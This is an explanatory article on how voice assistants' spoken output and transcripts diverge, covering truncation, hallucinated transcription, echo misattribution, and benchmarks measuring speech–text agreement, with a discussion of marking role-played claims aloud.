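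To match exactly what the user heard, the transcript has to be cut where the sound stopped, which is later than when the user began to speak. One user in the thread had the model recite the alphabet and started interrupting at C, but heard the letters up to F.

If the truncation works on the quack's turn, the correction is removed from the conversation that the model works from, so the model can still give it once the playwright has finished talking. If the truncation fails, the model may continue as if it had already given the warning. The playwright asked for a false line and is in little danger, but someone who overheard it from the next room has heard medical advice with no correction. If the app kept the full text, the saved transcript shows the assistant correcting the claim immediately, so the daughter who reads it later would be better informed than the people who were listening.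 Giving the warning before the line would avoid the problem but make the scene somewhat less funny.

Sound can also stop early when nobody interrupts. In *Realtime audio getting abruptly terminated after getting audio transcript since 17th Jan*, a developer reported in January 2025 that the full transcript arrived but the audio broke off after the model used an outside tool. The developer had to restart the session to continue the conversation. This is one person's account of one week, and the software has changed a good deal since.

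### Spoken but missing from the text

Missing text is harder to detect afterwards than extra text because the transcript may look normal. The most detailed recent account is *Bug Report*, from a team testing a shop assistant inside an online survey. The assistant was meant to help people choose an insurance plan for their devices, and it used OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

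On 1 June 2026, a participant told the assistant that they lived in Germany. The assistant correctly named the six plans available in the EU. According to the post, it then said, "I can help you cancel the subscription; the expiry date is 7/21". The participant had asked to choose a plan, and nobody had mentioned a subscription or a date. In the log, the assistant's turn lists the six plans and ends with the word "I". The voice continued for several seconds after that word, with no error message.

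The team saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. Their post doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't work out a rate, and it quotes the log but includes no recording. They asked OpenAI whether the behaviour was known and how to detect it, but the thread contains no answer. Their worry about research is understandable, because a participant might become confused or annoyed after hearing about the cancellation, and the researchers would find nothing in the transcript to explain it.

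Better evidence exists for older models. In a 2025 thread, *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a developer posted recordings and the complete data exchanged in two sessions. In one, the voice said more than twice as much as the transcript contained. In the other, it finished the transcribed text in Russian and then switched to Japanese. The developer had asked the model to talk and to call a function, meaning to send other software a command, in this case to set an emotion. The text of the command sometimes ended up in the transcript, and the voice then said something unrelated.

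Other users in the thread had the fault without making any function calls. One no longer had it after moving to the model that OpenAI released in June 2025, but someone else seems to have had trouble with the same version. In a separate report, *RealtimeAPI Producing Infinite Audio Deltas Near Function Call*, a developer heard buzzing or the repeated phrase "calling function now" about once in 50 calls, and the transcription contained neither.

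Two threads describe almost the same stray speech. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a user heard the voice talk about being promoted at work and wishing that Dad could be there. In December 2025, a developer who makes software for car dealerships reported the other case in *[BUG] Realtime API*. A caller heard the speech while the assistant was waiting for a tool result, and said it was weird. The developer has the audio, but the speech is not in the transcript.

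Another participant assumed that somebody's therapy session had leaked into the call. The repetition makes that less likely, because two unrelated businesses are unlikely to receive the same part of a stranger's conversation, whereas a model could repeat a passage it had learned in training. OpenAI confirmed neither explanation in the threads.

How the text and the voice come to differ is also unconfirmed. The models that Tan and colleagues studied alternate between text and sound. A model of this kind could in principle stop producing text and continue producing sound. OpenAI hasn't said whether its models work this way.

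The missing words could also be useful. If the text of the quack's turn stopped at "flu" but the voice went on to correct him, a deaf playwright would miss the warning that a hearing one would get.

### The user misquoted

In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Live API*, a developer describes saying "My wifi doesn't work" to a voice agent and seeing "My wife isn't well" on the screen. The model answered correctly about the wifi, so it had evidently processed the audio correctly and something else had produced the text.

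The error is hard to spot because the wrong sentence makes sense. If a transcript showed "My wife eye doesn't work", a reader would suspect the software. Here the reader sees a worried husband and an assistant that ignores his concern and talks about his internet connection.

Several other developers in the thread describe the same kind of error with Gemini 3.1 and, most recently, Gemini 3.8. One speaks Chinese to the model and sometimes gets Japanese or Korean text. That developer guesses that Google transcribes the speech separately from the model that answers it. This would fit the wifi case, but nobody from Google comments in the thread.

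OpenAI says that its Realtime interface uses a separate recogniser to transcribe the user. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives the example of a caller whose words appear in the transcript as "I had otoo accident", though the voice model correctly replies that the caller had an auto accident.

The user's words can also go missing from the transcript. In *Gemini Live API*, a different thread whose title begins the same way, a developer reports that transcription of the user's speech gets worse in long sessions of continuous audio and may eventually stop. The developer got accurate text by sending the whole recording at once after the user had finished speaking.

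### Words that the recogniser made up

Speech recognition software can mishear a word, writing "wife" for "wifi". It can also produce whole sentences with no basis in the audio, which researchers call hallucinations. In Goffman's terms, such a sentence has no animator, because nobody said it aloud.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the problem of invented text in transcripts widely known with *Careless Whisper*. They tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each recording twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for places where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these by hand and found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, about 1.4% of the total.

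In one recording, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed most of that correctly but then added a sentence of a recipe. On a second run, it added a different sentence. Other transcripts ended with "Thank you for watching!", probably because Whisper was trained on online videos. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or attributed an illness to somebody.

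Pauses seem to be part of the reason transcripts contain invented text. Recordings of people with aphasia had no speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% in the control group, and their transcripts contained invented text more often (1.7% against 1.2%).

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. The researchers found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time. The comparison somewhat favoured the other services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

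In a follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this bias. They compared six services on a larger set of aphasia interviews and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of recordings. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved people with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they can't show how today's services behave.

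In one of its examples, a speaker said that they had become ill with a "viral something", and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". This sounds like a treatment from the quack in the radio play, but the transcript attributed it to a real patient, and no one had performed the line or corrected it.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists and is no longer confined to Whisper. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise without speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of them and produced some output, if only a full stop, for every one. It also wrote words for 97% of 600 music clips. He attributes this to the part of Whisper that writes the text, which is a kind of language model. When the sound contains little information, it writes whatever is likely, because it was trained to write and not to stay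 silent.

The rate depends heavily on the method. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Barański and colleagues got text from the same version of Whisper for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that two other recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for about 25% of the files in a set of noise recordings, and that a FunASR model did so for 29%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers used their own set of recordings to show that their new system did better (4.5%).

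These tests all used recordings, many of them chosen to be difficult, so their results don't show how often a voice assistant would make such errors. But conversations do contain silence, as when the playwright leaves the microphone open for a minute while thinking about the next scene. If the recogniser invented a sentence during that silence, the assistant in a cascade would reply as if the playwright had said it. With a speech-to-speech model, a sentence invented by the separate recogniser might appear only in the transcript, where the assistant would seem to have ignored it.

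Words the user never spoke can also come from the developer. *Realtime Transcription mode Leaking System Prompt* describes an application whose transcripts of the user's speech sometimes contained part or all of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for the model. This happened mostly after long pauses. If the playwright's app had the instruction "Play any character the user asks for", that sentence could appear in the chat under the label "You".

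### The assistant's words under the user's name

Applications usually tell the parties apart by where the sound comes from, and attribute whatever arrives through the microphone to the user. But when the assistant speaks through a loudspeaker, the microphone may pick up its speech too.

Phones and browsers normally prevent this with echo cancellation, which subtracts the sound the device is playing from the sound the microphone records. The software needs access to the audio being played, which it may not have if an application assembles the model's audio itself.

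An echo can also come from the phone network. In another Google forum thread, *Gemini Live API*, a developer who ran Gemini 3.1 over internet phone lines reports that the phone company's equipment sent the model's voice back along with the caller's. Gemini treated the echo as the caller speaking, so it transcribed fragments of its own speech, such as "I'm sorry," and "How can", as the caller's words and stopped in the middle of a sentence. It then resumed where it had stopped, which left broken-up turns in the transcript. A setting that ignores sounds shorter than 200 milliseconds removed the briefest echoes but let longer phrases through.

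A second developer in the thread had the same trouble with Gemini 3.8 in a smartphone browser, even with echo cancellation switched on. The user said nothing, but the model's words appeared in the transcript as the user's. A desktop test with a simulated echo worked properly. The developer confirmed the false attributions in the transcripts but said the cause might be the browser, their own code or Google's interface.

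OpenAI's forum has similar accounts going back to 2024, when the first poster in *Issue with realtime api user interruption* found that the assistant kept interrupting itself on a computer. A user in *Realtime API Echo Cancellation Bug on iOS Safari* estimates that it happened in about a quarter of their sessions in Apple's Safari browser, where the assistant could go on answering itself for four to six messages. Telephone services have a further difficulty because, as the developer in *RealTime API echo issue when on speaker phone* points out, a business can't choose what phone its callers use or whether they put it on speaker.

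Headphones stop the echo between a loudspeaker and a microphone. OpenAI's ChatGPT help page suggests trying them when ChatGPT interrupts people or stops speaking, but they don't stop an echo from the phone network.

In the radio play, an echo would make the transcript misleading. The microphone would pick up the quack's line, and "Antibiotics cure the flu" would appear as a message from the user, followed by the assistant's explanation that this is false. A reader would see an assistant politely correcting a badly informed person and have no reason to suspect a performance. Adding a role tag to the assistant's message wouldn't help, because the quack's line is now in the user's message.

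The December 2025 thread *[BUG] Realtime API*, which the car dealership's developer later joined, began with a report of a stranger case of wrongly credited text. Over three days, transcripts of phone calls with the gpt-realtime model contained pieces of a role-playing game, program code and markers from the model's internal vocabulary, all presented as the assistant's speech. The fault affected 3 users and 14 messages. The developer who reported it believed the text came from other customers' sessions.

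The text about games and code may have come from other sessions, but the evidence is thin. A model can also produce such text unprompted, and the developer had no recordings to compare with the transcripts. The developer first wrote that callers probably heard normal speech, because they didn't react to the odd text, but later wrote that callers kept asking whether anyone could hear them, so perhaps no sound played. A member of OpenAI's Realtime team asked for details by email. This is the only one of these reports with a visible reply from the company, but the thread doesn't include any findings from the team.

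### What developers do about it

The simplest remedy for errors in the transcript of the user's words is to send the same audio to both the model and a separate speech recogniser. One developer in the thread about the wifi, *Gemini Live API*, uses Gemini for the conversation and a dedicated recogniser for the on-screen text, helped by a list of names and technical terms. Others object that this adds cost and another program that can fail, when speech-to-speech models were attractive because they replaced several programs with one. The second recogniser may give a better record of what the user said, but it still doesn't show what the model understood. If the model mishears "quack" as "quick", a correct transcript will make its answer look inexplicable.

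Another developer in that thread has Gemini pass the user's request to a separate tool and keeps the text the tool receives. The text improves most when the developer tells Gemini to correct it from context, but then it may no longer be what the user said. For example, a playwright who deliberately mispronounces the name of a medicine, to show how a quack character should say it, could get the correct spelling back.

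In OpenAI's "out-of-band transcription" recipe, the voice model itself transcribes the user. In its sample sessions, the model used context from earlier in the call. It wrote the caller's name as "Minhajul Hoque", while the separate recogniser wrote "Minhaj ul Haq" in one session and used Arabic script in another. The model also kept the words "this is important", which the recogniser dropped.

OpenAI estimates that the method costs three to five times as much as the separate recogniser if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation.

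One of OpenAI's samples also contains a failure that the accompanying text doesn't discuss. The recogniser transcribed the caller's turn as "Hello", but the voice model transcribed it as "Hello. How can I help you today?" According to the usage record, the voice model's request contained no audio. The model apparently had nothing to transcribe and wrote a likely greeting, so in its transcript the caller seems to be offering help to the insurance company.

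The sample program mutes the microphone while the assistant is talking. This prevents echo but also stops the caller from interrupting, which is why the developer with the smartphone problem rejected muting. The recipe also covers only the user's half of the conversation, so it would not reveal the invented cancellation date or a correction that the playwright never heard.

A developer can transcribe the assistant's half of the audio again after the call. One participant was considering this in *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, where users report phrases missing sometimes from the text and sometimes from the sound. The application must have kept a recording, and to catch words the user never heard, it has to transcribe what the device played rather than everything the server sent. OpenAI keeps audio clips from ChatGPT's Live and Advanced conversations for 30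 days, and normally deletes audio from Standard conversations after transcribing it.

A new transcript of the assistant's channel may again contain invented text. The assistant is silent while the user talks, so a separate recording of its voice has long gaps, and these can lead a recogniser like Whisper to make up words. Developers can remove the silence before transcription with voice-detection software, or delete phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Zolkepli finds these measures useful but notes that they leave the recogniser itself unchanged. Deleting known phrases also removes them when someone really says them, as would happen if the quack hosted a video channel and ended with "Thank you for watching".

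Training a recogniser to stay silent can also make it miss real speech. The quietest model that Zolkepli tested, a version of Whisper adapted for Malay, wrote words for 16.7% of the clips of room noise, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken. Ordinary Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli added training clips in which a synthetic voice says the commonly invented phrases, so that the model would learn to write them when they are spoken. His best version invented words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without a voice.

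A more drastic option is to go back to a cascade. A participant in *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest* recommends it for people who can't tolerate differences between the speech and the transcript, "so that text is truth". The voice then reads a reply that already exists as text, which makes a stray monologue about Dad much less likely. But the same participant expects delays, and another had given up a cascade because it got names and email addresses wrong. A cascade also doesn't prevent interruptions, so the playwright can still laugh over the correction, and the application still has to work out where the sound stopped.

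Developers could catch some faults without transcribing the audio, by comparing its length with the length of the text. In the June 2026 case, the voice went on for several seconds after the last written word, and a program could have flagged that turn for someone to listen to. The comparison would miss smaller differences. For example, if the voice said that antibiotics can't cure flu and the text had "can", the lengths would match.

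## How agreement between speech and text is measured

A developer who has heard a fault twice can't tell whether it affects one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. To estimate how often speech and text differ, researchers ask several voice models the same questions, save the text and audio of every answer, and use software to compare the two.

### Counting the words that differ

Usually, a speech recogniser first transcribes the spoken answer. Software then normalises the transcript and the model's own text by removing differences nobody could hear, such as capitalisation and punctuation. Finally, a program lines up the two texts and counts the words that the transcript substitutes, leaves out or adds. Dividing that count by the number of words in the model's text gives the word error rate.

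Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of spoken conversation that is mostly in Chinese, turn this into a score for agreement:

consistency = 1 − word error rate

For Chinese answers they count characters instead of words, since written Chinese has no spaces to show where a word ends.

Suppose the playwright steps out of the play and asks the assistant about flu. The assistant's 100-word text includes the sentence "Antibiotics do not cure the flu", but the voice leaves out "do not". The listener hears the assistant, speaking for itself, repeat the quack's line that antibiotics cure the flu. Two missing words in 100 give an error rate of 2/100 and a consistency of 0.98, the same score as if the voice had dropped "of course" from another sentence. In Chinese, the reversal can lower the score even less, because a single character, 不, is often enough to say "not".

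The formula can also give a negative result. In one session that developers posted on OpenAI's forum, the voice said more than twice as much as the transcript contained. The added words outnumbered the words in the transcript, so the error rate was above 1.

Role tags hardly affect the score. Normalisation removes quotation marks, and italics are formatting, so an app could lose both without changing the result. A tag made of words, such as "[quack doctor]", can lower the score. If the software keeps words in brackets, it counts the tag as two words missing from the speech, and the caption would score better without it. If the software deletes bracketed words, the tag has no effect.

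*VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Ant Group, compares sounds rather than characters. It transcribes the speech with Whisper, converts the transcript to pinyin (the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters) and compares it with the model's text. The result is a phoneme error rate, where phonemes are the sounds that distinguish words. The Mandarin words for "he" and "she" sound alike but have different characters, so a recogniser that confuses them makes a character error but not a phoneme error.

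### Where two benchmarks disagree

TELEVAL (Li and colleagues) tested 12 models, and VocalBench-zh tested 14 models and a cascade. Ten models appear in both. The table converts TELEVAL's consistency scores back into error rates, so lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Error rate in TELEVAL | Phoneme error rate in VocalBench-zh |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
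| Freeze-Omni | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 5.7% | 33.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 68.4% | 2.8% |

The other two models in TELEVAL were a December 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, with an error rate of 1.9%, and SpeechGPT-2.0-preview, with 16.7%. In VocalBench-zh, three models from the VocalNet family had error rates between 1.2% and 1.9%, and VITA-Audio had 5.1%.

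The cascade in VocalBench-zh provides a baseline for the other figures. Its text-to-speech software reads out a finished text, so almost all of its 0.8% error rate must come from misreadings or recogniser mistakes. A model with a rate near 1% may therefore say exactly what it writes, because the method can't measure much more finely than that. Recogniser mistakes are unlikely to explain most of a 20% or 30% error rate, unless the speech was hard to understand.

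Transcription errors may partly explain why MiMo-Audio-Instruct did worst in TELEVAL by a wide margin but quite well in VocalBench-zh. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can add to the measured difference between speech and text, and distorted speech makes them more likely. The model's speech in TELEVAL scored 1.80 on an automatic estimate of sound quality, while ten of the other 11 models scored 3.2 or more. Step-Audio-2-mini had the worst result in VocalBench-zh but a moderate one in TELEVAL. The two teams used different questions and counted different units, and they may have run the models with different settings. A single benchmark's figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a model's captions would match its voice.

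The MiMo result also shows why comparing speech with text matters for other scores. Li and colleagues grade most of a model's abilities, including safety, from its text. MiMo-Audio-Instruct had the highest score on their safety and morality questions, 99.36%, although the transcript of its speech matched less than a third of what it wrote. That score is based on the text, which a user with the screen off would never see.

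Answer length may explain some of the differences between the benchmarks. *VocalBench-zh* combines short factual answers with longer ones, such as cooking instructions. Many models' speech matched their text well on the short answers, but several models did notably worse on the long ones, where the voice repeated phrases, skipped fragments or stopped too early. Stopping early leaves out the end of the text, which in the radio play is the correction.

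An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed. At a rate of 5%, a model could drop one word in 20 from every answer, or it could speak 19 answers perfectly and leave the twentieth unspoken. The first pattern would make the model mildly annoying to follow with captions, while the second would usually make it seem flawless, so users would have little reason to check.

### Checking the answer instead of the words

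Another way to compare speech and text is to ask questions that have a right answer and check whether the answer is correct in both. A wrong number then counts as a failure even if every other word matches. Tan and colleagues did this with Step-Audio-2-mini, scoring both the internal text it produced while speaking and a transcript of its speech. The same program extracted the final answer from each.

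At first, the speech was correct on 28.67% of the spoken mathematics questions and the text on 32.45%, a gap of 3.78 points. After the researchers retrained the model to write better answers while speaking, the speech was correct on 36.16% and the text on 58.92%. This widened the gap to 22.76 points, or about 319 of the 1,402 questions.

Tan and colleagues' main measure, the "output-mode gap", is easy to confuse with a measure of agreement between speech and text. It is the drop in accuracy from the model's text-only answers to the text it produces while speaking, so it doesn't measure the audio. The retraining made the model much more consistent by this measure, cutting the gap from 42.87 points to 16.26, but what the model said aloud moved further from what it wrote.

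The training method helps explain how this could happen. The researchers used the model in its text-only mode as a teacher for the same model in its speaking mode. Before the speaking model wrote each piece of text, the teacher received the same spoken question and the text so far, without the accompanying sound. Training then moved the speaking model towards the teacher's prediction for the next word. This improves the text directly, but the only goal added for the sound was to keep the model's audio predictions close to the original ones.

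They also tested versions without some of these parts. When they left out the protection for the sound, the internal text was right 59.99% of the time and the speech 29.74%. In another version, the teacher's influence extended to the model's whole vocabulary, including the tokens for sound, which the teacher never produces in text-only mode. That version had the most accurate internal text of all, at 60.70%, but the least accurate speech, at 11.20%, so a developer who compared these versions by their captions would choose the one with the worst speech.

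Besides the recogniser's errors, some of the gap may come from the program that looks for the final answer, which can miss an answer the voice phrased unusually. But all the retrained versions were scored with the same recogniser and program, and their internal texts were about equally accurate. The accuracy of their speech still ranged from 11% to 36%, so most of that variation must come from the speech.

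The gap doesn't always grow with this training. Baichuan-Audio-Instruct's gap rose from 3.7 to 7.0 points on the same questions but shrank from 4.0 to 2.8 on a second set of mathematics problems. The gap is also a net figure, because a question where only the speech is right cancels out one where only the text is right. The share of questions on which text and speech disagree could therefore be larger than the gap. The method also checks only the final answer, so text and speech would count as agreeing if both gave the right number after completely different reasoning.

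### A model that listens

Businesses that use voice agents on the telephone worry most about small errors in important details. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) note in *EVA-Bench*, the software company ServiceNow's test of such agents, that one wrong character in a confirmation code barely affects a transcript's word error rate but makes the code useless. They use an audio language model, which takes in sound as well as text, to check the agents' own speech.

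A simulated caller phones each agent with a task, such as rebooking a flight. The benchmark has 213 tasks, and each agent attempts every task five times. The judge listens to the agent's speech and decides whether it accurately reproduces the intended text, especially details like codes, dates and amounts of money. The resulting score is called speech fidelity. To pass on accuracy overall, a conversation must score at least 0.95 on speech fidelity, and the agent must also complete the task and stay faithful to its instructions. The judge's ratings are binary, so the score is probably the share of the agent's turns that the judge accepts. If so, one rejected turn fails any conversation in which the agent has fewer than 20 turns.

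Seven of the 12 systems were cascades, which the table lists by their speech recogniser, language model and text-to-speech software. In the two hybrids, a model processes the audio directly and writes a reply, which text-to-speech software reads out.

| Type | System | Average speech fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | 0.989 |
| Cascade | Cohere, Gemma-4-26B, Voxtral | 0.983 |
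| Cascade | Ink-whisper, Haiku-4.5, Sonic 3 | 0.983 |
| Cascade | Scribe, Gemini-3-Flash, Conversational v3 | 0.977 |
| Cascade | Nova-3, GPT-5.4-mini, Aura-2 | 0.974 |
| Cascade | Parakeet-1.1, Gemma-4-31B, Kokoro | 0.954 |
| Cascade | Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | 0.913 |
| Hybrid | Ultravox-Realtime | 0.971 |
| Hybrid | Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-TTS | 0.969 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.996 |
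| Speech-to-speech | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 0.995 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT-Realtime-mini | 0.977 |

Even a cascade, which has a finished text before it speaks, doesn't always read that text correctly. Two cascades list the same text-to-speech software, Voxtral, but one scored 0.983 and the other 0.913, perhaps because one language model wrote text that is harder to read aloud. Across all the systems, most failures were wrong, missing or confused characters in codes and similar details. A caller can't tell from the context that a code is wrong.

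Two speech-to-speech models have the highest scores, but they were scored on a different test. Bogavelli and colleagues treat these models as having no intended text, because they produce audio directly, without a separate written reply for the voice to follow. The judge therefore checks only whether the agent correctly speaks the key details from the caller or the company's database. For most of their other measures, the researchers transcribe the audio afterwards. The score of 0.996 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 is therefore good evidence that it reads out booking codes correctly, but no evidence that the transcript OpenAI supplies matches the speech.

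If a cascade's voice dropped "do not" from "Antibiotics do not cure the flu", the judge could catch the omission by comparing the speech with the written reply. With a speech-to-speech model, the judge would be listening for details like names and numbers, and might miss the error because those details would be unchanged.

### How far to trust the judge

Bogavelli and colleagues compared their judge with human listeners on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For speech fidelity, agreement was 0.777 between the judge and the humans and 0.754 between two humans. The judge is therefore about as dependable as a person on this task, though two people also disagree fairly often.

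A study of different judges gives less reason for confidence. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) examined two judges that Salesforce uses for its own customer-support agent, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges and three people rated 152 conversations and 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately damaged, scoring each recording from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

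In EVA-Bench, the quality closest to speech fidelity is how well the agent pronounces names, numbers and similar details. Gemini's rating of this quality was within one point of the human average for 66.5% of recordings. On a measure where 1 means two raters put the recordings in the same order and 0 means no relation, Gemini scored 0.13 with the humans, and the humans scored only 0.09 with one another. Gemini matched the human raters about as well as they matched each other, but agreement was very low in both cases.

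The low figures are partly due to the quality of the recordings. Most were good, and the average human rating for pronunciation was 4.71 out of 5. When nearly every recording gets a 4 or a 5, small differences of taste determine the ranking. But the high ratings also make the 66.5% less impressive, because a judge that gave every recording a 5 would be within one point whenever the humans averaged 4 or more.

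In EVA-Bench, the judge checks the speech against a text or a list of details, whereas Salesforce's judges received only the recording. A judge without the text can notice that a number is mumbled, but can't tell from the sound that a clearly spoken "fifteen" was "fifty" in the reply.

When Sayyad and colleagues damaged clips by cutting off the loudest peaks of the sound, human ratings for clarity fell on all eight clips they analysed, while Gemini's fell on none. Background noise lowered the humans' pronunciation ratings but mostly left Gemini's unchanged. Most of the other comparisons found no significant difference, though with eight clips at most, the researchers could have detected only large ones. None of the six kinds of damage was designed to remove a small word like "not" and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

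Changing the judge can change the scores even when the speech stays the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking of the recordings matched the humans' about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, but its clarity ratings averaged 1.52 points lower than the humans'. A company that switched to it might think its agent's voice had deteriorated. Companies are likely to use such judges anyway because they cost less than human raters. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that three people would need about 35 working hours to rate 100 conversations, while the model would do it for a few dollars.

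### Scoring who spoke, and in what role

These measures don't check whether the words are attributed to the right party. Researchers who transcribe meetings can't assume they are, so they also score the speaker labels.

The diarisation error rate adds up the time taken by speech that the software missed, speech it detected when nobody was talking, and speech it gave to the wrong person, then divides the total by the length of all the speech. The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) counts errors in words instead. It joins everything each person said into one text, and everything under each label in the transcript into another. It then tries every way of matching people to labels, counts the word errors for each, and keeps the lowest result.

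Suppose a user says "Play a quack doctor" and the assistant says, as the quack, "Antibiotics cure the flu," then adds a correction: "That's false. A virus causes flu. Antibiotics act on bacteria." The user has spoken 4 words and the assistant 14. If an echo moves the quack's line into the user's message, an ordinary word error rate for the whole conversation is still zero, because every word is present and in the right order. cpWER compares each speaker's text separately, so it counts four extra words for the user and four missing words for the assistant, or 8 errors in 18 words (44%).

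Meeting software needs the matching step because it typically produces labels like "speaker 1", and it doesn't matter which person gets which number. In a chat with an assistant, each label has to go with the right speaker, but if an app swapped "You" and "Assistant" throughout, cpWER would match them the other way round and not count the swap as an error. A test of voice assistants should therefore keep the labels fixed.

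Even with fixed labels, neither measure covers roles. The assistant produced both the quack's line and the correction, so a transcript that puts all 14 words under "Assistant" is perfect by both measures. The main scores in TELEVAL, VocalBench-zh and EVA-Bench also don't depend on role tags. In one VocalBench-zh role-play task, the model has to answer as a firefighter when a resident asks whether it is safe to go home after a fire. A language model rates the quality of the answer, but not whether a reader could tell that the firefighter is a character.

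To adapt the meeting measures, a tester could write scenes in which every word has a known role, have an assistant perform them, and count the words that the transcript puts under the wrong role. In the assistant's turn, leaving out the quack's tag would put 4 of 14 words under the wrong role, an error rate of 29%. Ending the tag too late, after "That's false", would misplace only 2 words, or 14%, but it is the more harmful mistake. A useful test would therefore have to count the assistant's words under a character's name separately from a character's words under the assistant's name.

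## Whether the sound or the text counts when they differ

A caption could assign every word to the right role and still not help someone who is driving. The driver hears a calm voice recommend antibiotics for flu. The spoken words match the caption, but the label "[quack doctor]" appears only on a screen that the driver shouldn't be reading.

This suggests a short argument that a written label can't qualify a spoken claim by itself:

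1. A mark affects how a person takes a claim only if it reaches that person.
2. Many people who hear a voice assistant see no text while it speaks.
3. A written mark therefore does nothing for those people, so any mark they need has to be in the sound.

### Testing the argument on the quack's line

A mark has to reach the person before they act on the claim, and they have to notice the mark and understand it.

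After speaking the quack's line, the assistant says aloud that it is false. Anyone who hears both sentences learns not to rely on the quack's, even if they think the assistant has changed its mind, so listeners don't need a role mark here as long as the correction plays. If the playwright interrupts after "flu", or the scene has ten false claims in a row before the assistant comments, listeners have little to go on except the wording and the tone of voice.

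Many people probably hear an AI assistant without seeing its text. ChatGPT works in CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps in a car, and OpenAI tells people to set the app up before driving and leave the device alone while the car is moving. A conversation can also continue while the phone is locked or the user is in another app. Someone who calls a business and reaches a voice assistant usually has no text at all. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the number of people who listen without looking. The argument would hold for a single driver, but the number matters to a company deciding whether a spoken mark is worth adding.

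Written marks are still useful to people who can see them. Someone who reads captions with the volume off can't hear a spoken mark, so they need a written one. The conclusion applies only when people need a mark, and some listeners don't because they already know the voice is playing a role.

### Objections to a spoken mark

The playwright is one of those listeners. They asked for a quack, so a spoken label before his line would only repeat what they had just told the assistant. Anthropic treats an assertion as performative when both speakers know it isn't sincere, and here they both know that without any mark.

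A passenger who gets into the car after someone has asked the assistant to play a character doesn't know that it is playing one. The person who asked can also lose track. Suppose they ask the assistant to play a kindly village pharmacist and, half an hour later, start asking the pharmacist about their own cough. They remember asking for a character, but they may not know whether the advice is still part of the scene, because their request marked only the start of the role. A mark is therefore most useful where the assistant enters or leaves a role, and much less useful on every line in between.

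A transcript can later correct a false impression for a listener who noticed something odd and has access to the chat. The passenger usually can't open it because it is in the playwright's account. They also have no reason to look for it if the claim sounded plausible, and they may already have asked a doctor for antibiotics. Even the playwright would find no role tag in ChatGPT's transcript, and the words might be wrong. Later correction seems good enough for a wolf's boasts in a bedtime story, but not for medical advice.

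The objection that a spoken mark spoils the fiction is harder to answer. "The quack says" before every line would ruin a comic scene, and listeners might soon stop noticing it. Announcing the character once, at the start, disrupts the scene much less, but anyone who starts listening later misses the announcement. A distinct character voice could mark the whole speech without interrupting it, if listeners recognise it as acting.

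How much a label may spoil a performance depends on what could happen if somebody believes the line. A child who hears a wolf threaten to blow a house down needs no label, but a false claim about medicine, played where other people can hear it, is worth labelling even if that slightly weakens the joke.

### Bystanders and shared clips

A bystander may hear only the line "Antibiotics cure the flu" and miss both the announcement at the start of the scene and the later correction. The only mark they might notice is one that lasts through the line itself, such as an acted voice.

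No design can protect everyone who overhears part of a conversation. A radio drama usually has several voices and sound effects, which help people who overhear it recognize it as fiction. The assistant, however, may speak the quack's line in the same voice that gave the family sincere advice about a fever last week, so a bystander who has learned to trust that voice has more reason to believe the line.

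People who hear only a clip of the conversation can have the same problem. A screen recording keeps any captions on the screen, but a sound recording loses the written labels, and it also loses the request if that came before the recording started. An announcement before the line helps if the recording stops early, and a correction afterward helps if it starts late. Someone who wants to mislead people can cut out both. An acted voice is harder to remove because the words themselves are spoken in it.

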